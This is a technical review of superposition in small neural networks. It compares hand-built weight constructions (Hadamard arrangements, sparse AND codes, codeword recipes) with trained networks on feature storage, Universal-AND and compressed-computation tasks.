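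The bounds also don't depend on sparsity and give all features equal weight, although sparsity and the features' relative weights both affect which arrangement is best. When Elhage and colleagues made one of five features about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement changed from a pentagon to two opposite pairs, with the rare feature left out.

### Hand-built weights for many features

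The bound on total overlap is more useful when there are many features. In *The Persian Rug*, Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024) trained a version of the toy model with separate encoder and decoder matrices on equally common features. In a network with 512 features, each active 4.5% of the time, every feature's response to itself was close to 1.29, and its responses to other features looked like random noise around zero. Every bias was close to −0.18.

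With enough features, the small contributions each one receives from the others add up to a bell-shaped error, and only the size of that error affects the loss. A designer can therefore use any sufficiently irregular arrangement that minimises total overlap, and then only has to set the bias and the strength of each feature's response to itself.

Cowsik and colleagues took their arrangement from a Hadamard matrix, a square table of 1s and −1s whose rows are all at right angles to one another. The smallest useful example has four rows:

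| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Row 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Row 4 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

To store four features in two dimensions, the designer keeps two rows of the matrix and uses each column as one feature's arrow. Rows 2 and 3 work because they give four different arrows, (1, 1), (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, −1), which are the corners of a square. Rows 1 and 2 give features 1 and 3 the same arrow, so no decoder can tell them apart, even though both choices have the minimum total overlap of 4 after the arrows are rescaled to length 1. In a large matrix, randomly chosen rows are very unlikely to produce identical arrows.

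Cowsik and colleagues chose the rows at random and found the two remaining numbers by numerical search. The resulting network had essentially the same loss as trained networks over a range of compression ratios. Its weights form a regular pattern like a Persian rug. Trained weights lack this pattern, so it makes no difference to the loss. Because only two numbers were fitted, the network counts as hand-built by any reasonable definition, and trained networks have almost no advantage over it.

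Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, reached a compatible result with 10,000 features, about 50 of them active at a time. They predicted the loss by assuming that the average squared overlap is as small as theory allows and that errors follow a bell curve. Their predictions closely matched the losses of trained networks. For networks wide enough to store every feature, the predictions were slightly too high, but the difference disappears as the numbers of features and active features grow. They acknowledge that the bell curve overestimates the large errors that get past the ReLU, so the difference may come from that approximation.

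Their theory also shows when a designer should leave features out. Below a critical width, trained networks ignored some features even though all were equally common. This width is roughly proportional to k·log(n/k), where n is the number of features and k is the average number active. Below this width, a construction that stores every feature, like the Persian rug, isn't the best choice.

### Closeness to the bound says little about training

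Borobia and colleagues tested whether a trained network's closeness to the Welch bound is evidence that training discovered an efficient arrangement. They divided the average squared interference under the best linear readout by the minimum that the total bound allows. A ratio of 1 means the arrangement reaches the bound.

Seven untrained, random arrangements had ratios between 1.0000 and 1.0005. Forty published matrices from trained models, including 24 sparse autoencoder decoders, had ratios between 1.0055 and 1.2018. Each trained matrix was further from the bound than a random arrangement of the same shape.

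This is because the ratio depends only on how evenly the features share the available dimensions. Each feature in a pentagon has 2/5 of a dimension, for example. If all shares are equal, the ratio is exactly 1, and random arrows in a large space have nearly equal shares. Duplicated arrows can have equal shares too. Borobia and colleagues point out that several copies of the same perpendicular axes also reach the bound, even though features with the same arrow can't be told apart.

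A more practical measure is how many features can be active before a linear threshold is certain to fail for some feature. The test networks had twice as many features as dimensions and were trained on the fourth power of the error. In 50 dimensions, trained arrangements allowed four active features and random ones allowed three. In 400 dimensions, they allowed ten and eight. The trained advantage in the underlying score shrank from 42% to 18%, but every network had the same number of training steps, so the largest may have been undertrained. Networks trained on squared error did far worse than random ones, and their arrows had very unequal lengths. In 100 or more dimensions, their weakest feature became unreadable as soon as two features were active. In 50 dimensions, it was unreadable even with one active.

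Training therefore improves on random arrows, but theory offers better arrangements. Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved that when features are either 0 or 1 and the arrows form an equiangular tight frame, the toy model can identify every active feature as long as no more than about √m are active. Their guarantee for random arrows covers only about √(m/log n) active features. Training might have a smaller advantage over an equiangular tight frame, or none.

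### Features that are not equally common

Real features differ in how often they occur. Guo and colleagues varied how unequal these frequencies were while keeping the average number of active features fixed. The trained networks' loss fell as the frequencies became more unequal. The simplest theory, which gives every stored feature the same amount of space, predicts no such improvement in large networks.

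The trained networks gave common features more space, which reduced interference where it would occur most often. Unequal shares also raise Borobia and colleagues' ratio, so a network can move away from the Welch bound while its loss improves. This may partly explain why the published dictionaries had higher ratios than random arrangements. Sparse autoencoders trained on a randomly initialised language model had ratios of only 1.0038 to 1.0065, which suggests most of the excess comes from what a trained model has learned.

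Guo and colleagues' correction for unequal frequencies correctly predicts the changes in space, arrow length and bias. But the correction is accurate only when the frequencies are nearly equal, and they did not build a network from it to compare with the trained ones. For storage alone, the known gap is therefore close to zero when features are equally common and uncertain when they aren't. Poorly placed arrows are unlikely to explain a tenfold gap on tasks where a network also has to compute something from equally common features.

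## Why does a trained network compute many ANDs differently from the proved construction?

A layer that computes must combine features as well as store them, and one of the simplest combinations is a logical AND, which is 1 if two features are both active and 0 otherwise. Theorists have proved that a layer with sparse weights, most of them zero, can compute a very large number of ANDs with few neurons. Training on the same task has instead produced dense weights, none of them zero. The published explanation is that dense weights give a smaller error, but it relies on a formula that does not hold at the size of the trained network. Random weights can also compute the ANDs, so training explains only part of the network's success.

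### The Universal-AND task

Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni (2024) posed the *Universal-AND* problem in *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*. The input is m Boolean features, at most s of which are active at once. A single layer of d ReLU neurons processes them, and a linear read-out must then return the AND of every pair. The aim is to use as few neurons as possible. They don't count the read-out, because they treat the layer as part of a larger network whose later parts use only the ANDs they need.

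One neuron can compute one AND exactly, since max(0, v₁ + v₂ − 1) equals 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. With 100 features there are 4,950 pairs, so computing every AND this way takes 4,950 neurons. This works however many features are active, which is more than the task requires. If three features are active, only three of the 4,950 ANDs are true and all the other neurons output zero. Because so few ANDs are true at once, a smaller layer can use each neuron for many pairs.

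### The proved construction

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, by Hänni and colleagues, gives a construction in which each feature connects to a random set of neurons. Each weight is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and every bias is −1, so a neuron outputs zero unless at least two of its input features are active. To read off the AND of features 1 and 2, one averages the outputs of all neurons that have both as inputs.

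Suppose features 1, 2 and 3 are active. Every neuron in the average outputs at least 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and those also connected to feature 3 output 2. The expected read-out is therefore 1 + p instead of 1. If features 1, 3 and 4 are active, the AND is false, but a neuron in the average still outputs 1 if it is connected to one of features 3 and 4, and 2 if it is connected to both. The expected read-out is then 2p instead of 0. These errors are always positive, and a smaller p reduces them.

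But p can't be too small, because the read-out needs neurons that the two features share. A pair shares p²d neurons on average. Hänni and colleagues choose

p = log²m / √d

which gives each pair about log⁴m shared neurons. That is enough to make it very unlikely that any pair has far fewer. The error is then at most about s²·log²m/√d when one or both features of the pair are active, and about s³·log⁴m/d when neither is.

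In the proved construction, for a fixed s and a large enough m, about log⁸m/ε² neurons are enough to keep every read-out within ε of the right answer on every allowed input. The number of ANDs grows as m², but the number of neurons grows only as a power of log m. If the input features are themselves in superposition, the width grows roughly as √m, which is still far slower than the number of ANDs.

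### How few neurons are enough?

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, study a related task in which a network must compute a list of m′ ANDs in a given order, with both its inputs and its outputs in superposition. They prove that the network needs at least on the order of √(m′·log m′) neurons, and they construct one with about √m′·log m′, which exceeds the lower bound by a factor of only √(log m′).

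The lower bound comes from counting. One architecture must be able to produce the ANDs in any order, with only its weights changing. There are 4,950! ways to order 4,950 ANDs, so the weights must hold at least log₂(4,950!) bits, or about 54,000. At eight bits per weight, that is about 6,700 weights, which would fill a matrix with 82 rows and 82 columns. In general, the number of bits grows as m′·log m′ for m′ ANDs, and a square matrix for n neurons has n² weights, so n must grow at least roughly as the square root of m′.

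A layer of n neurons can therefore compute at most about n²/log n ANDs of this kind, although it can store a number of features that grows exponentially with n. The bound still holds if the network gets a fixed share of inputs wrong, as long as that share is below half. Shi and colleagues point out that this share is measured only over inputs that make one of the requested ANDs true, because otherwise a network that always output zero could stay within the error limit.

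Adler and Shavit's construction uses a fixed number of layers and is exact when at most two features are active. Allowing s active features makes the network larger by a factor of about s·2ˢ·log m. For features that appear in few ANDs, the construction gives each AND its own random set of neurons and connects both features to that set. For features that appear in more than m′^(1/4) ANDs, it gives each feature a set that all its ANDs reuse, as Hänni and colleagues do. In Universal-AND with 100 features, that threshold is about 8 and every feature appears in 99 ANDs, so every feature needs a reusable set.

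For large m, Hänni and colleagues' width of log⁸m is far below Adler and Shavit's lower bound, but the results don't conflict. In Hänni and colleagues' task, the inputs and outputs are not in superposition, and the neuron count doesn't include the read-out's many weights. Shi and colleagues add that Universal-AND always involves the same ANDs, so the weights don't need to record which ones to compute.

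### What training found

Vaintrob and colleagues had listed training a network on Universal-AND as an open direction. Newgas (2025) did this in *Compressed Computation*, using 100 features and 1,000 neurons, with exactly three features active at a time. Each feature had its own input and each AND its own output, so only the hidden layer had too few neurons to give each AND its own. The read-out had 10 million weights, far more than Adler and Shavit's lower bound on parameters.

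The loss was a root-mean-square error with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Since only three of the 4,950 ANDs are true at once, a network that always output zero would have a mean squared error of 0.0006. Newgas therefore weighted the loss so that pairs with zero, one and two active features contributed equally.

After training, the weights going into each neuron took only two values, in no visible pattern. Typically, a weight was 0.1 with probability about 0.75 and −0.25 otherwise. Since neither value is close to zero, every neuron responds to every feature, and the read-out for each AND uses every neuron.

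To see how this computes an AND, take features 1 and 2 and sort the neurons by their weights from these two features. There are four classes:

| Class | Weight from feature 1 | Weight from feature 2 | Proportion | Share at p = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.1 | p² | 56.25% |
| B1 | 0.1 | −0.25 | p(1 − p) | 18.75% |
| B2 | −0.25 | 0.1 | p(1 − p) | 18.75% |
| C | −0.25 | −0.25 | (1 − p)² | 6.25% |

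(The paper gives the proportion of class C as p(1 − p), which must be a misprint, since the four shares would then add up to 112.5%.)

With a bias of 0.05 and no other active features, the neurons in each class give these outputs:

| Class | Neither feature active | Only feature 1 | Only feature 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
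| C | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Combined: 4(A + C − B1 − B2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When both features are active, a class A neuron receives 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.25. A class B1 neuron receives 0.1 − 0.25 + 0.05 = −0.1, which the ReLU sets to zero, and the other two classes also output zero. The combined value is therefore 4 × 0.25 = 1, and the combination equals the AND in all four cases. The trained read-out closely matched this combination, with positive weights on classes A and C and negative weights on the other two.

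The combination also cancels interference. If feature 2 is inactive, its weight makes no difference, so classes A and B1 have the same average output, and so do classes B2 and C. The four averages then cancel to zero whichever other features are active. Individual neurons still have random errors, which the read-out reduces by averaging over hundreds of neurons.

Combining the same four classes with different coefficients gives any other Boolean function of two features. For example, (20/3)·B1 + (20/3)·B2 − (40/3)·C gives the exclusive OR, which is 1 if exactly one of the features is active.

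Newgas found the same circuit at almost every width, and narrower networks had larger errors. The circuit disappeared when about ten or more features were active at a time. Some networks instead learned to output roughly 0.4 times the number of active features in the pair, and in others the first layer stayed at its random starting values.

With 4,950 neurons, the hidden layer could use a separate neuron for each AND, which would make every output exact. Training still produced the dense circuit, with its random errors, so a hand-built network is better at that width. Weight decay may be partly responsible, because it favours spreading a computation over many small weights. But training doesn't always lead to dense weights. Borobia and colleagues report that a loss based on the fourth power of the error leads to sparse codewords on a related task.

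### Does a smaller error explain the dense weights?

Newgas argues that the dense circuit is more accurate than the proved construction when few features are active. Newgas supports this by comparing the variance of the two read-outs, which measures the size of their random errors.

In the sparse construction, each of about s other active features adds 1 to a neuron with probability p, so their total has variance s·p(1 − p). Newgas assumes that the ReLU multiplies this by some constant β. The read-out averages about dp² neurons, so its variance is

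β·s·p(1 − p) / (dp²) = β·s(1 − p) / (dp)

Substituting p = log²m/√d turns dp into √d·log²m. The variance is therefore O(s/(√d·log²m)), where O(·) means that constant factors are left out.

In the dense circuit, each active feature adds either 0.1 or −0.25, which differ by 0.35, so a neuron's variance is β·0.35²·s·p(1 − p). As more features become active, the inputs to the neurons spread out and the four classes become harder to tell apart. The read-out then needs larger weights, and Newgas estimates a total of about 4√s for each class. Adding up the errors from the four classes gives

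β·0.35²·s·p(1 − p) × 16s / (d·p²(1 − p)²) = 1.96·β·s² / (p(1 − p)·d)

Here p stays fixed as the network grows, so the variance is O(s²/d). It falls faster with width than the sparse construction's variance because the read-out averages over all d neurons. Ignoring constants, the dense circuit has the smaller variance when

s < √d / log²m

This condition fails for the network that Newgas trained. With natural logarithms, log²100 is about 21.2 and √1000 is about 31.6, so p is about 0.67 and the condition requires s to be below about 1.5. The experiment used s = 3, and an AND can be true only if at least two features are active. With constants included, Newgas's formulas give the dense circuit a variance about 60 times larger than the sparse construction's.

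The construction isn't sparse at this size either, since it connects each feature to two-thirds of the neurons. Lowering that fraction, p, to 0.1 would require a width d of about 45,000 neurons, while using one neuron per AND requires only 4,950. At p = 0.1, the construction uses fewer neurons than one per AND only when there are more than about 570 features.

All of this is consistent with the original theorem, which applies to large m and ignores constant factors. Even the base of the logarithm is such a factor, and here changing it from 10 to 2 raises p from about 0.13 to about 1.4, which can't be a probability. With natural logarithms, the theorem's error term s²·log²m/√d is about 6, for outputs that should be 0 or 1. If the hidden constant in the width log⁸m/ε² were 1, the construction would need more than about 33,000 features to keep the error to at most 1/2 with fewer neurons than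 one per AND. Vaintrob and colleagues expected real networks to differ substantially from their constructions to have low error at a finite size.

The growth rates may well favour dense weights in very large networks, but they can't explain what happened with 100 features and 1,000 neurons.

### The error that the variance leaves out

A better explanation starts with the sparse construction's systematic error, which the variance formula leaves out. The errors of p and 2p in the earlier example are always positive, so averaging over more neurons doesn't remove them. The table gives the expected read-outs when three features are active, using the averaging read-out for the sparse weights and 4(A + C − B1 − B2) for the dense ones.

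| Active features in the pair | Correct answer | Sparse, p = 0.67 | Sparse, p = 0.1 | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 1.05 | 0.03 | 0 |
| One | 0 | 1.34 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1.67 | 1.10 | 1.05 |

With p = 0.67, as the formula prescribes, the read-out is above 1 even when neither feature is active, so the network is useless. A sensible designer would instead choose p = 0.1, so that each pair shares about ten of the 1,000 neurons. Weighting the three cases equally, as Newgas did, would then give a mean squared error of about 0.027, compared with about 0.007 for the dense weights.

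Much of that difference comes from the read-out. The combination A + C − B1 − B2 also cancels the systematic error when the weights are 0 and 1, and it only needs rescaling so that a true AND gives 1. With the same sparse weights, this read-out lowers the error from 0.027 to about 0.014. Switching to the dense weights then halves the error again.

These estimates assume simple read-outs and independent random weights, and a read-out fitted to the particular network would do better in each case. They suggest that the dense circuit does have a smaller error at this size, as Newgas thought, but for a different reason. The averaging read-out was easy to analyse, but it did not use most of the neurons, including those that could have cancelled its errors.

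### A random first layer does much the same

Newgas also ran a control that kept the first layer's random starting weights and trained only the read-out. This hybrid network developed a similar pattern of read-outs. Training the first layer as well, which gave it two-valued weights, reduced the loss only by a constant factor.

Hänni and colleagues had already proved that such a network can work. In a second construction, they draw the first-layer weights from a bell curve centred on zero and set every bias to zero. They read off an AND by adding the outputs of neurons whose weights from the two features have the same sign and subtracting the outputs of the rest. This is the pattern A + C − B1 − B2 again, so the trained circuit resembles their second construction much more than their first.

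The idea is easiest to see in a network whose neurons square their inputs instead of applying a ReLU. Suppose every weight is randomly 1 or −1. The square of w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ + … includes the term 2w₁w₂v₁v₂. If the read-out multiplies each neuron's output by w₁w₂ and averages the results, this term becomes 2v₁v₂, because w₁²w₂² is always 1. The other terms keep a random sign and average out to zero, leaving twice the AND of the two features.

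A ReLU does the same thing less efficiently. Suppose the two features are active, no others are, and the weights have variance 1. Neurons whose weights on the two features have the same sign then output 0.80 on average, while those whose weights have opposite signs output 0.33, and the read-out uses this difference. When either feature is inactive, both groups have the same average output.

Even with random weights, the error scales the same way as in the trained circuit. In the second construction, each read-out weight has a size of about √s/d, and each neuron's output has a variance of about s. Summing over d neurons gives a total variance of about d × (s/d²) × s = s²/d. By these estimates, training the first layer reduces the error by a constant factor but doesn't change how it scales with s and d.

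The random network can also count as hand-built under the lenient definition, because least squares can find its read-out without gradient descent, even with weight decay.

Readable ANDs are therefore weak evidence that training built a circuit to compute them. Hänni and colleagues give a similar warning about linear probes, which are read-outs fitted to a network's activations to test whether it represents some concept. A probe may find a concept that the rest of the network never uses.

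Training still produced the two-valued weights, which likely help in part because the two values are well separated, so every neuron contributes to every pair. A weight drawn from a bell curve is often close to zero, which makes the neuron nearly useless for any AND involving that feature. Newgas doesn't explain why training produced the values 0.1 and −0.25, or why the positive value was about three times as common. With those values in that ratio, the average weight is close to zero, so the contributions of other active features roughly cancel.

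A designer could copy this by drawing each weight at random from the same two values and then solving for the read-out. If the trained weights have no further structure, the copy should do about as well. But the trained network could have structure that a random draw lacks, such as class sizes that are more even across all 4,950 pairs than chance would make them. Comparing the copy's loss with the trained network's would test this.

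## How much of the advantage survives when the task is cleaned up and the mechanism copied?

Researchers have made such a copy for a simpler task called *compressed computation*, in which 50 neurons have to compute 100 ReLUs. The obvious hand-built design has about 28 times the trained network's loss, while a hand-built copy of the trained network's mechanism has a loss only 12% higher than the network's. These figures are for a corrected version of the task, because in the first version the trained network's advantage came from an unintended feature of the target.

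### Fifty neurons for a hundred functions

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced the task in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* because they wanted a small network for testing methods that split a network's weights into meaningful parts. The network has 100 input features, each of which is usually zero and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. Output i should be xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ). A *residual connection*, which copies a layer's input straight to its output, supplies the xᵢ, so the 50 neurons only have to compute the 100 ReLU terms.

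One neuron can compute one ReLU exactly, so the naive design gives 50 features a neuron each and ignores the other 50. An active feature is positive half the time, and the average of x² is then 1/3, so ignoring it costs an expected squared error of 1/6. Averaged over all 100 features, half of which have no error, this is 1/12, or 0.083. (These losses are divided by the probability that a feature is active, so that they don't depend on sparsity.)

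The trained network reached about 0.06 and handled all 100 features about equally well. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), which used the same network as a test case, says the network appears to combine several neurons to compute each function. This looked like computation in superposition and a clear advantage for training over the hand-built design.

### How the mixing matrix arises

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) showed in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* that the advantage had a different source. Stefan Heimersheim worked on both papers.

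Braun and colleagues had given each feature a fixed random direction of length 1 in a 1,000-dimensional space. Output i is how far the network's final vector extends along direction i. Random directions in such a large space are nearly perpendicular, but two of them still typically overlap by about 1/√1000, or 0.03.

Suppose feature 1 has the value 1 and its direction overlaps with feature 2's by 0.03. The residual connection then adds 0.03 to output 2, which should be zero, and the neurons have to supply −0.03 to cancel it. The neurons' real target is therefore

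y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where Mᵢⱼ is minus the overlap between directions i and j, and the diagonal of M is zero. Bhagat and colleagues call M the *mixing matrix*, because it mixes other features into each output. They showed algebraically that the original network is equivalent to a plain one-layer network trained on this target.

Each entry of M is small, but an active feature affects 99 other outputs. The squares of its 99 overlaps add up to about 0.1, compared with 1 for the ReLU term, so the mixing is large enough to matter.

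### Why mixing lowers the loss

This extra term can make the task easier, although one would expect the opposite. A case with two features and one neuron shows how. Suppose exactly one feature is active at a time, with value 1 or −1.

Without mixing, the designer can use the neuron only for feature 1. The squared error is then 1 when feature 2 is positive and 0 in the other three cases, which averages 0.25. Alternatively, the neuron can add the two features and send half of the result to each output. Whenever either feature is positive, both outputs are wrong by 0.5, so the squared error is 0.5. The average is again 0.25, so sharing the neuron does not reduce the error.

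With mixing of 0.2 between the two features, the correct outputs when feature 1 equals 1 become 1 and 0.2. A shared neuron can send 0.6 to both, for a squared error of 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32. When a feature equals −1, the neuron outputs zero and misses only the mixing term, for an error of 0.04. The average is 0.18, below the best loss without mixing. Mixing makes the correct outputs for the two features more alike, so one neuron can approximate both more closely. Negative mixing would make sharing worse, but a network with 100 features can share its neurons among groups whose mixing is mostly positive.

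The same reasoning gives an estimate for the full network. Assume that M is symmetric and random with entries of typical size σ, that one feature is active at a time, and that the encoder has no negative weights. The lowest possible loss is then about

(0.5 − 8.5σ + 150σ²) / 6

The linear term is the gain from using the neurons for the 50 directions in which the mixing reinforces the ReLU term. The quadratic term is mixing that the neurons fail to reproduce. With σ = 0, the formula gives 0.083, the loss of the naive design. The random directions in the original network correspond to a σ of about 0.032. The formula then gives a loss of 0.064, close to the 0.06 that training reached.

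### Removing the mixing

Bhagat and colleagues trained networks with different amounts of mixing, varying σ from 0 to 0.08. The loss fell until σ reached about 0.03, then rose. The estimate above has its minimum at σ = 0.028. A random symmetric M reproduced the original results almost exactly, so they did not depend on the particular directions that Braun and colleagues had drawn.

When M was set to zero and the inputs were sparse, the trained network no longer beat the naive design. Bhagat and colleagues also tested whether the mixing merely helps gradient descent find a good solution that would also work without it. They took a network trained with mixing and continued its training on the clean target, and its loss immediately went back to the naive level.

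The weights also followed M closely. Each neuron read from and wrote to directions mostly within a 50-dimensional space determined by M, and the network made little use of the other 50 dimensions. The product of the decoder and encoder matrices describes how strongly each feature affects each output before the ReLU, and its entries correlated strongly with those of M.

The trained network did beat the naive design on the target it was trained on. The 0.083 figure is for the clean target. With mixing, a naive design that also corrects the mixing from its 50 chosen features would have a loss of about 0.11, so the real gap was larger than it seemed. But the comparison was between a network that had learned the actual target and a design made for a different one. Shi and colleagues conclude that comparing a network's loss with a baseline's also requires checking the mechanism.

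Bhagat and colleagues then tried to write weights for the actual target without training on it. They factorised M into two matrices, one with no negative entries, and used that one as the encoder. Numerical methods for this *semi-non-negative matrix factorisation* are also optimisers, but they use only M and no examples of the task. The resulting network's loss was below the 0.083 line for a range of mixing strengths, and it varied with σ much as the trained network's did. However, its loss was higher than the trained network's and its weights were less sparse. M therefore explains where the advantage came from, but this construction recovers only part of it.

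Trained networks had more success with dense inputs, where each feature is active at least about 20% of the time. They gave about half the features a neuron each and beat the naive design even without mixing. An ignored feature has a positive average output, so always predicting that average is better than predicting zero. The network has no biases to supply this average, but when many features are active, the sum of their neurons' outputs is roughly constant and can serve as a bias. A hand-built network with this offset matched or beat the trained networks on the clean target.

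### Why the exponent matters

In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection, so the target was exactly ReLU(x). Training under squared error again produced the naive design.

On inputs with one active feature, no training method could have beaten the naive design. The decoder turns 50 neurons into 100 outputs, so every output vector lies in a space of at most 50 dimensions. The 100 correct output vectors, one for each feature, are perpendicular to one another, so a 50-dimensional space can capture at most half of their total squared length. The other half is unavoidable error. The naive design puts all of that error on 50 features, and spreading it over all 100 can at best give the same total.

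Raising the errors to a higher power breaks the tie. In the example with two features and no mixing, a dedicated neuron makes one error of 1 for every two positive inputs, which averages 0.5 for any exponent. A shared neuron makes two errors of 0.5 on each positive input. With exponent k, these add up to 2 × 0.5ᵏ:

| Exponent | Dedicated neuron | Shared neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.354 |
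| 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.125 |

Sharing the error across features is better for every exponent above 2. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found the same thing in trained networks. They measured how unevenly the error was spread by dividing its standard deviation across features by its mean. With exponent 2, this ratio was 0.999, as expected when half the features have all the error. With exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8, it was between 0.028 and 0.046.

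They analysed the network trained with exponent 4. The target no longer contains any mixing, so the network can only achieve low error on all 100 features by sharing neurons, which makes it a real case of computation in superposition.

### How the trained network works

Most of the weights going into the neurons are around −0.02, and the rest are around 0.34. A feature's codeword is the set of neurons with large weights from that feature. Each codeword contains five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. Hänni and colleagues had proposed sparse random codewords of this kind for computing ANDs.

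If a feature has the value 0.5 and no others are active, each neuron in its codeword receives about 0.17 and outputs the same value. All other neurons receive a small negative input and output zero. The decoder then combines the codeword neurons' outputs into one. If the feature is −0.5, the codeword neurons receive about −0.17 and output zero, so the final output is close to zero, as it should be for a ReLU.

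Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim ran a swap test to confirm that the position of the active neurons identifies the feature. For every pair of features with codewords of equal length, they took the activations that feature i produces and placed them on the neurons in feature j's codeword. The largest output was always the one for feature j.

Features that share a neuron interfere with each other. Suppose every codeword has five neurons, every neuron is in ten codewords, and no two codewords share more than one neuron. Each feature then shares a neuron with 45 others. If the decoder averages the neurons in a codeword, an active feature adds 1/5 of its value to each of those 45 outputs. The squares of these errors sum to 45/25 = 1.8, but their fourth powers sum to only 45/625 = 0.072. If codewords had one neuron each, every feature would share its neuron with one other feature and add its full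 value to that feature's output, so both sums would be 1. Longer codewords are therefore worse under squared error but much better under fourth-power error.

Codewords also should not be too long. Fifty neurons form 1,225 different pairs. A codeword of five neurons contains ten pairs, so 100 codewords contain 1,000, and no pair has to appear twice. At length six, the codewords would contain 1,500 pairs, so some codewords would have to share two or more neurons and would interfere more strongly. This may be why five was the best length in the hand-designed networks described below, and why the trained codewords are barely longer.

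The trained decoder is more refined than a simple average. It is almost exactly proportional to the *pseudoinverse* of the encoder, the matrix that comes closest to undoing it (their cosine similarity is 0.996, where 1 would mean exactly proportional). An exact inverse is impossible because the encoder squeezes 100 numbers into 50. Applying the encoder and then its unscaled pseudoinverse returns only half of each feature on average, so the decoder also has to scale the result up.

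It doesn't scale it up all the way. A positive feature comes out at about 0.81 times its true value, because a stronger output would also strengthen the interference. By the Welch bound, 100 features in 50 dimensions interfere with one another by at least 0.1 on average. If outputs are s times the true value, one feature of size 1 causes a total fourth-power error of about

(1 − s)⁴ + 99 × (0.1s)⁴

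This is smallest at s = 0.82. Real codewords don't spread interference as evenly as the formula assumes, so the close match with 0.81 may be partly luck, but the trade-off is the same.

### Copying the mechanism with three numbers

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim turned this description into a recipe. Let C be a table with a 1 where a neuron belongs to a feature's codeword and a 0 elsewhere. The weights are then

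encoder = a·C + b·(1 − C)

decoder = c·(pseudoinverse of the encoder)

Here a is the weight inside a codeword, b is the weight outside it, and c is the strength of the output. The trained network has 10,000 weights. Once the designer has chosen the codewords, the copy has just these three numbers to adjust, and they were fitted to minimise the loss.

They filled in C in several ways. In the simplest, each feature gets a random codeword of a fixed length. In a *biregular* code, every neuron also belongs to the same number of codewords. A search can reduce the overlaps in either kind by repeatedly picking two connections at random and swapping their neurons if this doesn't increase the total squared overlap between codewords. The table compares the fourth-power losses of these codes with the trained network's. All the designed codewords have five neurons.

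| Encoder | Decoder | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|
| Naive design: one neuron each for 50 features | One neuron per output | 28× |
| Random codewords | Scaled pseudoinverse | 1.90× |
| Biregular codewords | Scaled pseudoinverse | 1.67× |
| Random codewords, overlaps reduced | Scaled pseudoinverse | 1.36× |
| Biregular codewords, overlaps reduced | Scaled pseudoinverse | 1.12× |
| Trained network's codewords, two values | Scaled pseudoinverse | 1.13× |
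| Trained network's codewords, two values | Trained | 1.06× |
| Trained network's codewords, all entries free | Scaled pseudoinverse | 1.05× |
| Fully trained | Trained | 1.00× |

Most of the advantage over the naive design comes from using shared codewords. Even random ones cut the loss from 28 times the trained network's to 1.9 times, removing about 97% of the excess. Giving every neuron an equal load and reducing the overlaps cuts it further, to 1.12 times.

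The trained network's own codewords do no better in this recipe than the best designed ones (1.13 against 1.12). Their general properties are enough to reproduce the performance, so training seems to have found codewords that are good for reasons people already understand.

The loss uses the fourth power of the errors, which also makes the remaining gap look larger than it is in practice. A loss 1.12 times as high corresponds to errors about 3% larger, because 1.03⁴ is about 1.12. By the same conversion, the naive design's errors are about 2.3 times as large as the trained network's, and the errors with random codewords are about 17% larger than the trained network's.

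Whether the best copy counts as hand-built depends on how much optimisation is allowed. Its three numbers come from fitting the loss, and its codewords come from up to 800,000 proposed swaps. But the search improves a property taken from theory and never measures the network's performance. A rule that banned optimisers but allowed fitting three numbers would exclude this copy and leave the 1.67× network as the best construction.

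A lenient rule might allow more than the 1.12× copy. With the encoder fixed, finding the best decoder for a fourth-power loss is a convex problem, so a standard solver could do it without gradient descent. The rule could then allow a network with the trained codewords, two encoder values and the best possible decoder, which would have a gap of 1.06 or less. Its codewords would still come from training, but designed ones would probably do about as well, because the choice of codewords mattered little in the recipe.

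### What the last twelve per cent consists of

The recipe simplifies the trained network by allowing only two values in the encoder and fixing the decoder to a multiple of the pseudoinverse. Letting every encoder entry vary lowers the loss from 1.13 to 1.05. Training the decoder instead, while keeping the two encoder values, lowers it to 1.06. The loss reaches 1.00 only when both the encoder and decoder are free.

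The weights inside the trained codewords vary by about 17% around their average. Neurons that belong to more codewords tend to have smaller weights, which makes sense because smaller weights reduce the interference passing through those neurons. The number of codewords per neuron accounts for about 67% of the variation. It can't be the only cause, because when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim let the entries vary in a biregular code, where every neuron belongs to the same number of codewords, the fitted weights still varied by about 15%. Forcing the weights to be equal raises the loss, so at least some of the variation is useful, but nobody has yet found a rule for it.

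The decoder's difference from the pseudoinverse is easier to explain, at least in outline. The pseudoinverse minimises squared error and is computed as if the encoder were purely linear, with no ReLU. This network's loss is a fourth power and its encoder has a ReLU, so the best decoder for this task should differ slightly from the pseudoinverse. A designer could test this by solving the convex problem for the best decoder and comparing the result with the trained one, but that would give only the decoder's numerical values, not a formula for them.

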